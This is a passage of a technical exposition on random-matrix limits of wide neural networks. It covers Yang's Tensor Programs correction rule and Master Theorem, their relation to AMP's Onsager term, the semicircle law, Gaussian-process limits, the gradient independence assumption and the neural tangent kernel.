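Many networks use the function $\max(x,0)$, known as ReLU. Its derivative is a step function, so the backward pass of such a network applies a function with a jump, and the derivative in the correction rule may not exist. Yang therefore gives a second formula for the coefficients. Let $y^1,\dots,y^k$ be the vectors already multiplied by $W^\top$, and set

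$$C_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[Z^{y^i}Z^{y^j}\big],\qquad b_i=\mathbb E\big[\hat Z^{W^\top y^i}Z^x\big],\qquad a=C^+b,\qquad \dot Z^{Wx}=\sum_i a_iZ^{y^i}.$$

$C^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals $C^{-1}$ when $C$ is invertible. The two formulas agree for differentiable functions by the Gaussian identity $\mathbb E[Zf(Z)]=\mathbb E[f'(Z)]$, which also produced the Onsager term in Bolthausen's iteration.

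As an example, take a matrix $A$ with entries of variance $1/n$, a standard Gaussian vector $v$ and the sign function. The only earlier vector is $v$, so $C=1$ and $b=\mathbb E|Z|=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. The Gaussian part has variance 1, because signs have square 1. Hence

$$A^\top\,\mathrm{sign}(Av)\approx0.80\,v+g ,$$

with total variance $1+2/\pi\approx1.64$. Rounding every coordinate of $Av$ to $\pm1$ therefore weakens the returning signal by only a fifth.

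The derivatives depend on how one writes the program, but the resulting limits do not. For differentiable $\varphi$, one can compute $\varphi\big(W(y+z)\big)$ with one matrix product, or as $\varphi(Wy+Wz)$ with two. Multiplying the result by $W^\top$ gives one correction along $y+z$ in the first case, and two corrections along $y$ and $z$ that add up to the same variable in the second.

### The Master Theorem

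The Master Theorem connects these symbolic variables to the actual vectors. Suppose that every function in the program grows no faster than some polynomial, and let $\psi$ be any test function with the same property. Then for any vectors $u^1,\dots,u^k$ in the program, almost surely,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi\big(u^1_i,\dots,u^k_i\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\,\psi\big(Z^{u^1},\dots,Z^{u^k}\big)\qquad(n\to\infty).$$

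With $\psi(a,b)=ab$, this gives the limit of an inner product divided by $n$. With a step function, it gives the limiting fraction of coordinates above a threshold. The program's functions and the test function can be discontinuous. The matrices must be Gaussian but need not be square, as long as the ratios of their dimensions converge to constants.

The program must also stay the same as $n$ grows. Consider $W^Lx$, where one $n\times n$ matrix with entry variance $1/n$ is applied $L$ times. By the theorem, its coordinates are Gaussian with the same variance as if $L$ independent matrices had been applied. Yet a high power of one matrix should stretch vectors along its leading eigenvector, while a product of independent matrices has no such preferred direction. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* reconciles the two by the order of limits, since $L$ is fixed while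 $n$ goes to infinity. The largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 by at most order $1/\sqrt n$, and the part of $x$ along the large eigenvalues shrinks as $n$ grows. The power at which the stretching begins to matter therefore increases with $n$ and eventually exceeds any fixed $L$.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Sharper results now exist for AMP with a symmetric Gaussian matrix. *For the Love of Message Passing* (Lovig, 2025) quotes a bound showing that, with high probability, the distance between an iterate and a Gaussian vector constructed alongside it is at most a power of $\log n$. Both vectors have length of order $\sqrt n$.

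### The proof, one vector at a time

The proof is by induction over the initial vectors and the matrix products, which is enough because every other vector is a function of these. Suppose the theorem holds for $g^1,\dots,g^m$, and let the next vector be $g^{m+1}=Ah$, where $h$ is a function of $g^1,\dots,g^m$.

We first condition on $g^1,\dots,g^m$, which gives us only linear equations in $A$, one for each earlier product with $A$ or $A^\top$. By the two-sided conditioning formula from the proof of state evolution, $A$ then has the same distribution as $E+\Pi_1\tilde A\,\Pi_2$, where $E$ is known, $\tilde A$ is an independent copy of $A$, and the projections $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ each remove a fixed number of the $n$ dimensions.

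Now multiply by $h$. The known part $Eh$ is a linear combination of earlier vectors $h^1,\dots,h^r$. Its coefficients depend only on averages over coordinates, which converge by the induction hypothesis. The fresh part is Gaussian noise, and its variance also converges for the same reason. Since $\Pi_1$ hardly changes any coordinate, we get

$$g^{m+1}_i\approx\sum_{s=1}^r a_s\,h^s_i+\sigma\zeta_i ,$$

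with constants $a_s$ and $\sigma$ and independent standard Gaussian numbers $\zeta_i$.

Finally, by the law of large numbers, the average of $\psi(g^1_i,\dots,g^{m+1}_i)$ over $i$ is close to its mean over the new noise $\zeta_i$. That mean is an average over coordinates of a function of $g^1,\dots,g^m$ alone, so the induction hypothesis gives its limit.

To find the coefficients $a_s$, Yang moves the matrix across an inner product. For any vectors $x$ and $y$, the inner product of $y$ with $Wx$ equals that of $W^\top y$ with $x$. He derives a similar identity for the two parts of the product,

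$$\mathbb E\big[Z^y\dot Z^{Wx}\big]=\mathbb E\big[\hat Z^{W^\top y}Z^x\big],$$

which fixes the correlation of the correction term with every earlier $y$. Since the correction is a combination of these $Z^y$, the correlations determine it, and solving for the coefficients gives the formula $a=C^+b$.

Yang writes that, for the version in which all functions are smooth, "the core idea is similar to the proof of Bayati and Montanari". He extends their proof to any program, with any number of matrices in any order. He also allows functions with jumps and degenerate covariances.

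### Jumps and degenerate covariances

The sketch above replaces random coefficients by their limits inside $\psi$. If $\psi$ has a jump, a tiny change in its argument can change its value by the size of the jump, so the replacement needs another justification. Yang averages over the new noise first, because Gaussian averages are smooth even when the function is not. For example, if $\psi$ is the step function at 0, the average of $\psi(a+\sigma\zeta)$ is the probability that $a+\sigma\zeta$ is positive, which is the smooth function $\Phi(a/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function.

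With the steps in this order, one can no longer drop the projection $\Pi_1$ before applying the law of large numbers, so the noise coordinates remain slightly correlated. If $\Pi_1$ removes a single direction, given by a unit vector $w$, then coordinates $i$ and $j$ of the noise have covariance $-w_iw_j$, and the squares of these covariances over all pairs add up to at most 1. Yang proves that a bounded sum of squared correlations is enough for a law of large numbers to hold for any polynomially bounded function $\varphi$ applied to each coordinate. The main step is to show that applying $\varphi$ to two standard Gaussians with correlation $c$ gives numbers whose covariance is at most $|c|$ times the variance of $\varphi$. The average over $n$ coordinates then has variance of order $1/n$, as it would for independent coordinates.

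Smoothing by noise fails as $\sigma$ tends to zero. The coefficients can also diverge, because computing them means inverting a matrix of inner products between earlier vectors, and this matrix may become singular in the limit. In AMP, Bayati and Montanari could rule this out because each new function varies with the latest noise. A general program has no such guarantee. For example, it may compute $Wy$, $Wz$ and $W(y+z)$, where the third product is the sum of the first two.

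Exact relations like this one cause no difficulty, because nothing new has to be proved about a vector that is a fixed combination of old ones. The proof could fail if a relation held only in the limit, as between $y$ and $y+w/\sqrt n$ for some third vector $w$. Yang's rank stability theorem rules out such relations. If $Z^y=b_1Z^{y^1}+\dots+b_kZ^{y^k}$, then almost surely, for all large enough $n$, the vectors themselves satisfy $y=b_1y^1+\dots+b_ky^k$ exactly. A program cannot produce a factor such as $1/\sqrt n$, because its functions do not change with $n$.

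Programs that can compute averages do not have this protection. The average coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector is a number $\theta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, so $y+\theta w$ is a vector of the problematic kind. Yang therefore has to assume rank stability for the extended language, as he did for all programs in 2019.

Dropping the smoothness assumption also strengthens the theory of AMP. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* writes AMP as a tensor program and obtains state evolution for any functions and test functions of polynomial growth. Unlike the theorem of Bayati and Montanari, this result covers a receiver that rounds its estimates to $\pm1$ in every iteration, and the share of coordinates that soft thresholding sets exactly to zero. It requires a stronger assumption on the data than their theorem does. The corollary takes the signal and the noise to be Gaussian,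 though Yang adds that a little more work would allow any distribution with all moments finite.

### The correction term is the Onsager term

We can now run AMP through the rules. Let $W$ have entries of variance $1/(2n)$ and set $A=W+W^\top$. This matrix is symmetric, and its off-diagonal entries have variance $1/n$, as in the SK model. Write $m^t=f_t(x^t)$ for smooth functions $f_t$, and let $m^0$ be an initial vector. The symmetric AMP iteration is $x^1=Am^0$ and then

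$$x^{t+1}=Am^t-b_t\,m^{t-1},\qquad b_t=\mathbb E\big[f_t'(Z^{x^t})\big].$$

As a tensor program, one step consists of the products $Wm^t$ and $W^\top m^t$, followed by a sum. The program would need the extended language if it used the sample average of $f_t'$, but it uses the limit of that average, which is a constant.

Denote the Gaussian parts of the two products by $P_t=\hat Z^{Wm^t}$ and $Q_t=\hat Z^{W^\top m^t}$. We show by induction that $Z^{x^{t+1}}=P_t+Q_t$, so that each iterate is purely Gaussian. For $x^1$ this is clear, because $m^0$ does not depend on the matrix and neither product has a correction. Suppose it holds up to $x^t$. Then

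$$Z^{m^t}=f_t\big(P_{t-1}+Q_{t-1}\big).$$

The correction term of $Wm^t$ is a sum over all earlier products with $W^\top$, which are $W^\top m^0,\dots,W^\top m^{t-1}$. But $Z^{m^t}$ contains only the Gaussian part of the last one, $Q_{t-1}$, and its derivative with respect to $Q_{t-1}$ is $f_t'(Z^{x^t})$. With $\sigma_W^2=\tfrac12$ this gives

$$\dot Z^{Wm^t}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[f_t'(Z^{x^t})\big]\,Z^{m^{t-1}}=\tfrac12\,b_t\,Z^{m^{t-1}} .$$

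By symmetry, the correction term of $W^\top m^t$ is the same. The two terms sum to $b_t\,Z^{m^{t-1}}$, which is the variable of the vector $b_tm^{t-1}$ that AMP subtracts. Subtracting it leaves $Z^{x^{t+1}}=P_t+Q_t$, and the induction continues.

State evolution follows at once. The variables $P_s$ and $Q_t$ are independent, and each family contributes half of the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Z^{x^{s+1}},Z^{x^{t+1}}\big)=\tfrac12\mathbb E\big[Z^{m^s}Z^{m^t}\big]+\tfrac12\mathbb E\big[Z^{m^s}Z^{m^t}\big]=\mathbb E\big[Z^{m^s}Z^{m^t}\big].$$

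For $f(x)=\tanh(h+\beta x)$ the coefficient $b_t$ is the $\beta(1-q)$ of Bolthausen's iteration.

Yang makes the identification in words. AMP subtracts the term explicitly, while in a tensor program one keeps it and follows it through everything that comes later. To see what this involves, leave the subtraction out and iterate $x^{t+1}=Af(x^t)$. Writing $G_t=P_t+Q_t$ and leaving out the $Z$'s on the left and in the derivatives, the rules give

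$$\begin{aligned}
x^2&=G_1+\mathbb E[f'(x^1)]\,m^0,\\
x^3&=G_2+\mathbb E[f'(x^2)]\,m^1,\\
x^4&=G_3+\mathbb E[f'(x^3)]\,m^2+\mathbb E[f'(x^2)]\,\mathbb E[f'(x^3)f'(x^1)]\,m^0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The last term appears because $x^3$ still contains $m^1$, which depends on the first product. The number of such terms keeps growing in later steps, and the iterates are not Gaussian because each $m^t$ is a nonlinear function of Gaussians. With the subtraction, one term per step is always enough.

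The two approaches are equivalent, because one can rewrite any iteration without corrections as AMP with memory. Lovig uses this rewriting and counts AMP, dynamical mean-field theory and Tensor Programs as one family of methods. Someone designing an algorithm can add the subtraction, but someone studying a given network cannot change its computation and so has to track the terms.

### The semicircle law from the rules

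As $n\to\infty$, the histogram of the eigenvalues of $A=W+W^\top$ approaches the density $\frac1{2\pi}\sqrt{4-x^2}$ on the interval from $-2$ to $2$. This is the semicircle law, and its edge at 2 determined the transition temperature in the TAP equations. Yang rederives the law from the Master Theorem to test the correction rule.

It suffices to find the limit of the average $r$-th power of the eigenvalues for each $r$, because these averages, the moments, determine the semicircle distribution. The sum of the $r$-th powers is the trace of $A^r$. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector independent of $A$, then the average of $z^\top A^rz$ over $z$ equals that trace. Define $z^0=z$ and $z^t=Az^{t-1}=Wz^{t-1}+W^\top z^{t-1}$, which is a tensor program without any functions. By the theorem, and a short truncation argument that handles the average over $z$,

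$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\,A^r\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb E\big[Z^{z^0}Z^{z^r}\big].$$

As before, let $G_t$ be the sum of the Gaussian parts of the two products that make up $z^t$, where the index now starts at 1.

There are no corrections for $z^1$, since the program has not used either matrix before. So $Z^{z^1}=G_1$, which has variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ and is independent of $Z^{z^0}$. The first moment is 0.

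For $z^2$, the vector $z^1$ contains $W^\top z^0$ with coefficient 1, so $Wz^1$ has the correction $\tfrac12Z^{z^0}$. The product $W^\top z^1$ has the same correction. Hence

$$Z^{z^2}=G_2+Z^{z^0},\qquad \mathbb E\big[Z^{z^0}Z^{z^2}\big]=\mathbb E\big[(Z^{z^0})^2\big]=1 .$$

The second moment is 1.

The pattern for later steps is simple. If $G_s$ appears in $z^t$ with some coefficient, then multiplying $z^t$ by $A$ brings back $z^{s-1}$, the vector that produced $G_s$, with that coefficient. Since $z^2$ contains $G_2$, the next vector is $Z^{z^3}=G_3+Z^{z^1}=G_3+G_1$. This contains $G_3$ and $G_1$, so the step after that brings back both $z^2$ and $z^0$:

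$$Z^{z^4}=G_4+Z^{z^2}+Z^{z^0}=G_4+G_2+2Z^{z^0}.$$

The fourth moment is 2. As a check, $z^\top A^4z$ is the squared length of $A^2z$ because $A$ is symmetric, and the variance of $Z^{z^2}$ is $1+1=2$.

| Power $r$ | Variable of $A^rz$ | Limit of the $r$-th moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $G_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | $G_2+Z^{z^0}$ | 1 |
| 3 | $G_3+G_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | $G_4+G_2+2Z^{z^0}$ | 2 |
| 5 | $G_5+G_3+2G_1$ | 0 |
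| 6 | $G_6+G_4+2G_2+5Z^{z^0}$ | 5 |

The numbers 1, 2, 5 are Catalan numbers, which continue with 14, 42 and satisfy $C_0=1$ and $C_{k+1}=\sum_{i=0}^kC_iC_{k-i}$. Yang shows that the coefficients of the variables obey the same recursion. The Catalan numbers are the even moments of the semicircle distribution, and its odd moments are zero, which completes the proof.

AMP gives the same numbers by removing the corrections instead of adding them up. With the identity as its function, AMP is $g_{t+1}=Ag_t-g_{t-1}$, starting from $g_0=z$ and $g_1=Az$, and its iterates are independent standard Gaussians in the limit. Since $Ag_0=g_1$ and $Ag_t=g_{t+1}+g_{t-1}$ for $t\geq 1$, the coefficient of $g_0$ in $A^rg_0$ is the number of walks of $r$ steps, each up or down by 1, that start and end at 0 and never go below it. For $r=4$ there are two such walks, up-up-down-down and up-down-up-down.

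The classical proof expands the trace into products of matrix entries and counts the products that do not vanish. It relies on the matrix being a simple function of its entries. In a neural network, the relevant matrices also contain diagonal factors such as $\varphi'(h)$, which depend on the weights through a nonlinear function, so the expansion becomes unmanageable. The tensor program rules also apply here unchanged.

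### Three treatments of the transpose

The 2019 manuscript already contained one theorem for programs without transposes, one for backpropagation and one for general programs. Each of the first three Tensor Programs papers covers one of these theorems.

Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, allows a program to reuse a matrix but not to use its transpose. This goes beyond the layer-by-layer argument of the background section, because all steps of a recurrent network share one matrix. The one-sided conditioning formula covers this case, and without transposes no correction terms arise, so every matrix product is Gaussian in the limit. Excluding transposes also allows the functions to grow much faster than polynomials, up to $e^{C|x|^{2-\varepsilon}}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$. The predictions are already accurate at moderate widths. For four architectures, Yang simulated 100 random networks at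 each of nine widths from 32 to 8,192, and the relative error of the predicted covariances fell like one over the square root of the width.

*Tensor Programs II* (2020) allows transposes in the way backpropagation uses them. The theorem covers $DA^\top u$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the coordinates of $Av$ on its diagonal and $u$ and $v$ are independent Gaussian vectors. It does not cover $A^\top Av$. The two-layer network at the start of this section shows the reason for the difference. By the correction rule with $\sigma_W=1$,

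$$\dot Z^{dx^1}=Z^{x^1}\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial\big(Z^v\varphi'(Z^{h^2})\big)}{\partial\hat Z^{h^2}}\right]=Z^{x^1}\;\mathbb E[Z^v]\;\mathbb E\big[\varphi''(Z^{h^2})\big].$$

Under the background section's condition that $v$ be independent with mean 0, the middle factor is zero, and so is the correction. The correction is also zero in deeper networks, because reversing the sign of $v$ reverses the sign of every vector in the backward pass. The derivatives in the correction rule also change sign, so their expectations are zero. This symmetry does not hold for $A^\top Av$.

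*Tensor Programs III* (2020) removes the restriction, and it is the version that contains the correction rule and the calculations above.

| Version | Transposes | Limit of a matrix product | Growth of the functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tensor Programs I* | None | Gaussian | Up to $e^{C\lvert x\rvert^{2-\varepsilon}}$ |
| *Tensor Programs II* | As in backpropagation | Gaussian | Polynomial |
| *Tensor Programs III* | Any | Gaussian plus a combination of earlier vectors | Polynomial |

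The general theorem of 2019 had a different form, which Yang called detransposition. One rewrites the program without transposes by replacing each $W^\top$ with an independent matrix and adding the missing correction as an explicit extra line after every product. The rewritten program has the same limits as the original, so the theorem for programs without transposes gives the limits of both.

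## Networks with random weights, before training

Before training, a neural network is a random function because its weights are random. Researchers learned a good deal about such functions without Gaussian conditioning. Some studied networks that use each matrix only once, while others computed gradients and assumed that using a matrix a second time does not affect the result.

### Wide networks as Gaussian processes

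Radford Neal made the first of these discoveries in his 1995 doctoral thesis. Take a network with one hidden layer and output

$$f(\xi)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\varphi\big(h_i(\xi)\big),\qquad h=W\xi,$$

with independent output weights $v_i$ of mean 0 and variance $\sigma_v^2$. Each neuron has its own row of $W$ and its own $v_i$, so the $n$ terms are independent and identically distributed. By the central limit theorem, $f(\xi)$ becomes Gaussian as $n$ grows. The same holds jointly for several inputs, and the covariance of $f(\xi)$ and $f(\xi')$ is $\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb E[\varphi(h_i(\xi))\varphi(h_i(\xi'))]$. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process, and its covariance function is its kernel.

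Neal wanted to understand the prior over functions that a network's random weights define. The Gaussian limit makes this prior explicit. It also makes predictions easy, because conditioning a Gaussian process on observed values only requires solving a system of linear equations.

In deep networks, the fixed-vector argument from the background section applies one layer at a time, and the covariance in each layer tends to a constant as the width grows. Neal studied deep networks numerically. Yang dates the rigorous proofs to around 2018, when two groups, Matthews and colleagues and Lee, Bahri and colleagues, analyzed fully connected networks. Proofs for convolutional networks followed.

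The layer-by-layer argument fails for a recurrent network because the network reuses the same matrix at every step. Yang's theorem for programs without transposes covers this case, and he used it to extend the Gaussian limit to every architecture expressible as such a program. He tested this on a recurrent network of width 1,000 that processes two sentences and outputs a number after each word. One sentence gives 7 numbers and the other 9, and the theorem predicts that all 16 are jointly Gaussian over the random weights. In the simulation, the final outputs for the two sentences closely followed the predicted joint distribution.

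The limit is a single Gaussian process only if the variance of the output weights is a fixed number. In *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2021) draw that variance at random, once for each network. Given the variance, the limit is still a Gaussian process, but averaged over the variance it is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different scales, which makes extreme outputs more likely. If the variance has an inverse gamma distribution, the result is a Student's t process.

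### How signals change with depth

The kernel of a deep network comes from a recursion over its layers. Let the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and add to each neuron a bias, a random constant with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Write $q^l$ for the average square of the inputs $h^l$ to layer $l$. Then

$$q^{l}=\sigma_w^2\;\mathbb E\Big[\varphi\big(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,Z\big)^2\Big]+\sigma_b^2 ,$$

with $Z$ a standard Gaussian number. For ReLU without biases, this is easy to evaluate. Half of the Gaussian values are negative and ReLU sets them to zero, so the expectation is $q^{l-1}/2$ and

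$$q^l=\frac{\sigma_w^2}2\,q^{l-1}.$$

With $\sigma_w^2=1$, the signal's mean square halves in every layer and is about $10^{-15}$ of its original size after 50 layers. With $\sigma_w^2=2.2$, it grows by 10% per layer and reaches 117 times its original size over the same depth. The mean square stays constant only when $\sigma_w^2=2$, which means the weights have variance $2/n$. Kaiming He and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to derive a popular initialisation in 2015.

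Preserving the size of a signal does not preserve everything about it. Take two inputs of equal length, and let $c$ be the correlation between the values that they produce in a layer. For ReLU with $\sigma_w^2=2$, the correlation in the next layer is

$$c'=\frac1\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)\Big).$$

For two inputs at right angles, $c$ starts at 0, takes the values 0.32, 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74 in the next five layers, and keeps rising towards 1. A very deep ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for all inputs of the same length.

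Poole and colleagues in 2016 and Schoenholz and colleagues in 2017 studied how such covariances change with depth, both for activations and for gradients. Let $p^l$ be the average square of the backward vector $dx^l$. Their recursion for it, with one input, is

$$p^{l-1}=\sigma_w^2\;\mathbb E\Big[\varphi'\big(\sqrt{q^l}\,Z\big)^2\Big]\;p^l .$$

For ReLU, $\varphi'$ is 1 for half of the neurons and 0 for the rest, so the factor is again $\sigma_w^2/2$. The variance $2/n$ that keeps the activations stable also keeps the gradients stable.

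For $\tanh$ the two recursions lead back to the spin glass. Let the weights have variance $\beta^2/n$ and give every neuron the same bias $b$. The average square $q$ of the neurons' outputs then settles at a solution of

$$q=\mathbb E\tanh^2\big(b+\beta\sqrt q\,Z\big),$$

which is the equation for $q$ in the SK model with external field $b$. The gradient factor is $\beta^2\,\mathbb E\cosh^{-4}(b+\beta\sqrt q\,Z)$, because the derivative of $\tanh$ is $1/\cosh^2$. This is the slope $\kappa$ that decides whether Bolthausen's iteration converges. The covariance between two inputs follows his function $\psi$, with each layer taking the place of one iteration.

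The gradients keep their size only on the de Almeida-Thouless line, where $\kappa=1$. If $\kappa<1$, they shrink with depth, and any two inputs become indistinguishable. If $\kappa>1$, the gradients grow, and even two very similar inputs drift apart. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.5$ and field 0.3, $\kappa$ is about 0.203, and ten layers reduce the mean squared gradient by a factor of about 8 million. These equations hold without an Onsager term because every layer has its own matrix.

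The signal propagation papers also let the depth go to infinity. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* points out that the limit theorems do not justify that step.

### The gradient independence assumption

The forward recursion has a simple proof, but the backward one does not, because the backward pass reuses the matrices of the forward pass. Schoenholz and colleagues derived the backward recursion by treating the transpose as a new, independent matrix, and found that its predictions were good. Yang and Schoenholz stated this treatment explicitly in 2017 as the gradient independence assumption.

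Yang writes that this assumption seems absurd at first glance. A matrix and its transpose contain the same numbers, and replacing $A^\top$ with a new matrix in the product $A^\top Av$ from the background section gives half the correct variance. The assumption looks even worse in a recurrent network, where the backward pass uses the same transpose at every step.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the output weights, although it concerns the hidden ones. Under the tensor program rules, the correction term vanishes if the output weights have mean 0, are independent of all other weights and appear nowhere else in the network. The assumption covers only the relation between the forward and the backward pass, so if the backward pass uses the same transpose at several steps, one still has to treat it as one matrix.

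The assumption can fail if a network has no random output weights and its output is simply the average of all neurons in the last layer. Yang's smallest example has $x^1=\mathbf 1$, the vector of ones, then $h^2=W^2x^1$ with weights of variance $1/n$, then the square function, and then an average over all neurons. Multiplying the gradients by $n$ to keep them of order 1, we get

$$dx^2=\mathbf 1,\qquad dh^2=2h^2,\qquad dx^1=2\,(W^2)^\top W^2x^1 .$$

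If the transposed weight matrix were independent of the original, the coordinates of $dx^1$ would be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. The tensor program rules add a correction term, which is $x^1$ times 2, the average derivative of $2h^2$ with respect to $h^2$. The true coordinates are therefore $2+2Z$, with mean 2 and mean square 8 instead of 4.

For a general function $\varphi$, the correction in the layer below the last is

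$$\sigma_w^2\;\mathbb E\big[\varphi''(Z^{h^L})\big]\;x^{L-1}.$$

The formula is the same as for random output weights, except that their mean is 1 instead of 0. For an odd function such as $\tanh$ without biases, $\varphi''$ is also odd and its average is zero, so the independence assumption still holds under the averaging.

For ReLU it does not. Take $\sigma_w^2=2$ and a signal with $q^l=1$ in every layer. The second derivative is a delta function at zero, and the coefficient of $x^{L-1}$ is $a=2/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.80$. The average square of $x^{L-1}$ is $1/2$, so the correction has mean square $a^2/2\approx0.32$, compared with a variance of 1 for the Gaussian part. One layer further down, the gradient contains $x^{L-2}$ with the same coefficient $a$, and the variance of the Gaussian part is larger by $a^2\approx0.64$ because the earlier correction has passed through another random matrix.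 This repeats in every layer.

| Layers below the last hidden layer | Mean squared gradient assuming independence | Correct limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.05 |

The assumption predicts gradients that keep their size, but they actually grow in proportion to depth.

### Recurrent networks

Yang tested the theory on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step and multiplies with its state. This controls how much of the state is kept. His LSTM had 1,000 neurons and random output weights. He ran it forward for 100 steps, with zero vectors as input, and then computed gradients backwards through 20 steps. For each step from 80 to 100, he compared the measured length of the gradient of the final output with the infinite-width prediction. For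 both of the random initialisations he tried, the predicted curves completely covered the measured averages. Practical LSTMs often have about 1,000 neurons, so the infinite-width limit was accurate here at a realistic size.

Before this, Chen and colleagues had approximated recurrent networks in 2018 by pretending that each step has its own matrix. They found that this works extremely well for simple recurrent networks but less well for gated ones. Yang's theorem explains the difference. In a simple recurrent network, the state is $h^t=W\varphi(h^{t-1})+b$. At any single step, the covariances between inputs obey the same recursion as with separate matrices. (Yang also states that the states at different steps are uncorrelated. This is true for an odd $\varphi$ without biases, but a shared bias alone already adds $\sigma_b^2$ to their covariance.)

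Gated networks also carry part of the old state forward unchanged, so the matrix can multiply the same vector more than once. The simplest network with this property is $h^t=h^{t-1}+W\varphi(h^{t-1})$. Let $\varphi$ be the identity and the weights have variance $1/n$, and start from a vector $h^0$ with average square 1. After two steps,

$$h^2=h^0+2Wh^0+W^2h^0 .$$

The three vectors are uncorrelated in the limit, so the average square is $1+4+1=6$. With two separate matrices, the middle term would be $W_1h^0+W_2h^0$, with average square 2 instead of 4, and the total would be 4. After four steps, the average square is 70 with a shared matrix and 16 with separate ones. Replacing the shared matrix with separate ones gives the wrong result because it treats copies of the same vector as independent. This happens even though no transpose is involved and every vector is still Gaussian.

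### The neural tangent kernel at initialisation

The gradients also determine how a network starts to learn. If we change the parameters $\theta$ by a small step that lowers the loss on an input $\xi$, the output at another input $\bar\xi$ changes in proportion to

$$\Theta(\xi,\bar\xi)=\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(\xi),\nabla_\theta f(\bar\xi)\big\rangle .$$

This is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. They write each weight matrix as $W=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt n}\,\omega$, where the entries of $\omega$ have variance 1, and train $\omega$. At finite width, the kernel is random because the weights are, but in the limit of large width it becomes a fixed function of the two inputs.

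To see why, consider a single weight matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\omega^l$ is the column vector $\nabla_{h^l}f$ times the row vector $(x^{l-1})^\top$, scaled by $\sigma_w/\sqrt n$. The inner product of two such matrices splits into two factors:

$$\big\langle\nabla_{\omega^l}f(\xi),\nabla_{\omega^l}f(\bar\xi)\big\rangle=\sigma_w^2\;\frac{x^{l-1}\cdot\bar x^{l-1}}n\;\big(\nabla_{h^l}f\cdot\nabla_{\bar h^l}f\big),$$

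where a bar marks quantities computed for $\bar\xi$. The first factor is a forward covariance and the second a backward covariance. Both converge, so the kernel does too. Biases contribute only the second factor.

In a ReLU network with three hidden layers, $\sigma_w^2=2$, no biases, and inputs scaled so that $q^1=1$, the forward covariances are the correlations $c$ computed above. Passing back through a layer with correlation $c$ multiplies the backward covariance by $1-\arccos(c)/\pi$.

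| Weights | Contribution to $\Theta(\xi,\xi)$ | Contribution to $\Theta(\xi,\bar\xi)$, inputs at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| First matrix | 1 | 0 |
| Second matrix | 1 | 0.13 |
| Third matrix | 1 | 0.33 |
| Output weights | 1 | 0.60 |
| Total | 4 | 1.06 |

A small gradient step on $\xi$ therefore changes the output at an unrelated input $\bar\xi$ by about a quarter as much as it changes the output at $\xi$. Jacot and colleagues showed that the kernel also stays constant during training under suitable conditions.

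The proof takes the widths to infinity one after another, starting from the first layer. This limit is unrealistic because real layers have similar widths, but it makes the proof easier. In the correction term, the sum of squared weights in a column runs over the $n^{l+1}$ neurons of the next layer, and each weight has variance $\sigma_w^2/n^l$, so the sum is about $\sigma_w^2\,n^{l+1}/n^l$. This is zero if layer $l$ is already infinitely wide while layer $l+1$ is finite, so the correction vanishes relative to the Gaussian part and no independence assumption is necessary.

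Yang proved convergence when all the widths grow together in fixed proportions. For random output weights, the limit matches the one Jacot and colleagues found. For a network that averages its last layer, the two limits differ because the correction survives only when the widths grow together. The proof also covers shared weights. A recurrent network uses the same matrix at every step, so the matrix contributes a sum over all pairs of steps, and each term is again a product of a forward and a backward covariance. Yang worked out the limiting kernels for a recurrent network, a transformer and a ReLU network with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron using its mean and spread over a batch of inputs. Simulations at widths from 64 to 8,192 matched all three kernels.

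### Singular values of the Jacobian

The recursion for $p^l$ gives the average size of the gradient, but the backward pass may stretch some directions and suppress others. To describe this we need the Jacobian of the network's body, the matrix of derivatives of $h^L$ with respect to $h^1$:

$$J=W^LD^{L-1}W^{L-1}\cdots W^2D^1 .$$

Here $D^l$ is the diagonal matrix with $\varphi'(h^l)$ on its diagonal. The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. If they are all close to 1, an error signal reaches the early layers nearly undistorted. Pennington and colleagues call this property dynamical isometry.

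In 2017 they calculated the distribution of these singular values at large width. They used free probability, a theory of large random matrices in which freeness plays the role that independence plays for random numbers. Write $\tau(M)$ for the trace of $M$ divided by $n$. Two matrices $A$ and $B$ are free in the limit if $\tau$ of any product that alternates between polynomials in $A$ and polynomials in $B$, each shifted to have $\tau=0$, tends to zero. From the eigenvalues of two free matrices, one can then compute the eigenvalues of their product. For example,

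$$\tau(ABAB)\to\tau(A^2)\tau(B)^2+\tau(A)^2\tau(B^2)-\tau(A)^2\tau(B)^2 .$$

So if $A$ and $B$ are positive and the eigenvalues of each average 1, the variance of the eigenvalues of $AB$ is the sum of the two variances.

We can apply this to a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=2$. The squared singular values of $J$ are the eigenvalues of $J^\top J$. If the weights and the diagonal matrices are free, these are the eigenvalues of a product of free factors, two for each layer. The factor $\frac12(W^l)^\top W^l$ has eigenvalues with mean 1 and variance 1, so their mean square is 2, which is the variance we found for $A^\top Av$. The factor $2(D^l)^2$ has eigenvalues 0 and 2 in equal numbers, so they also have mean 1 and variance 1. Each layer therefore adds 2 to the variance while the mean stays at 1.

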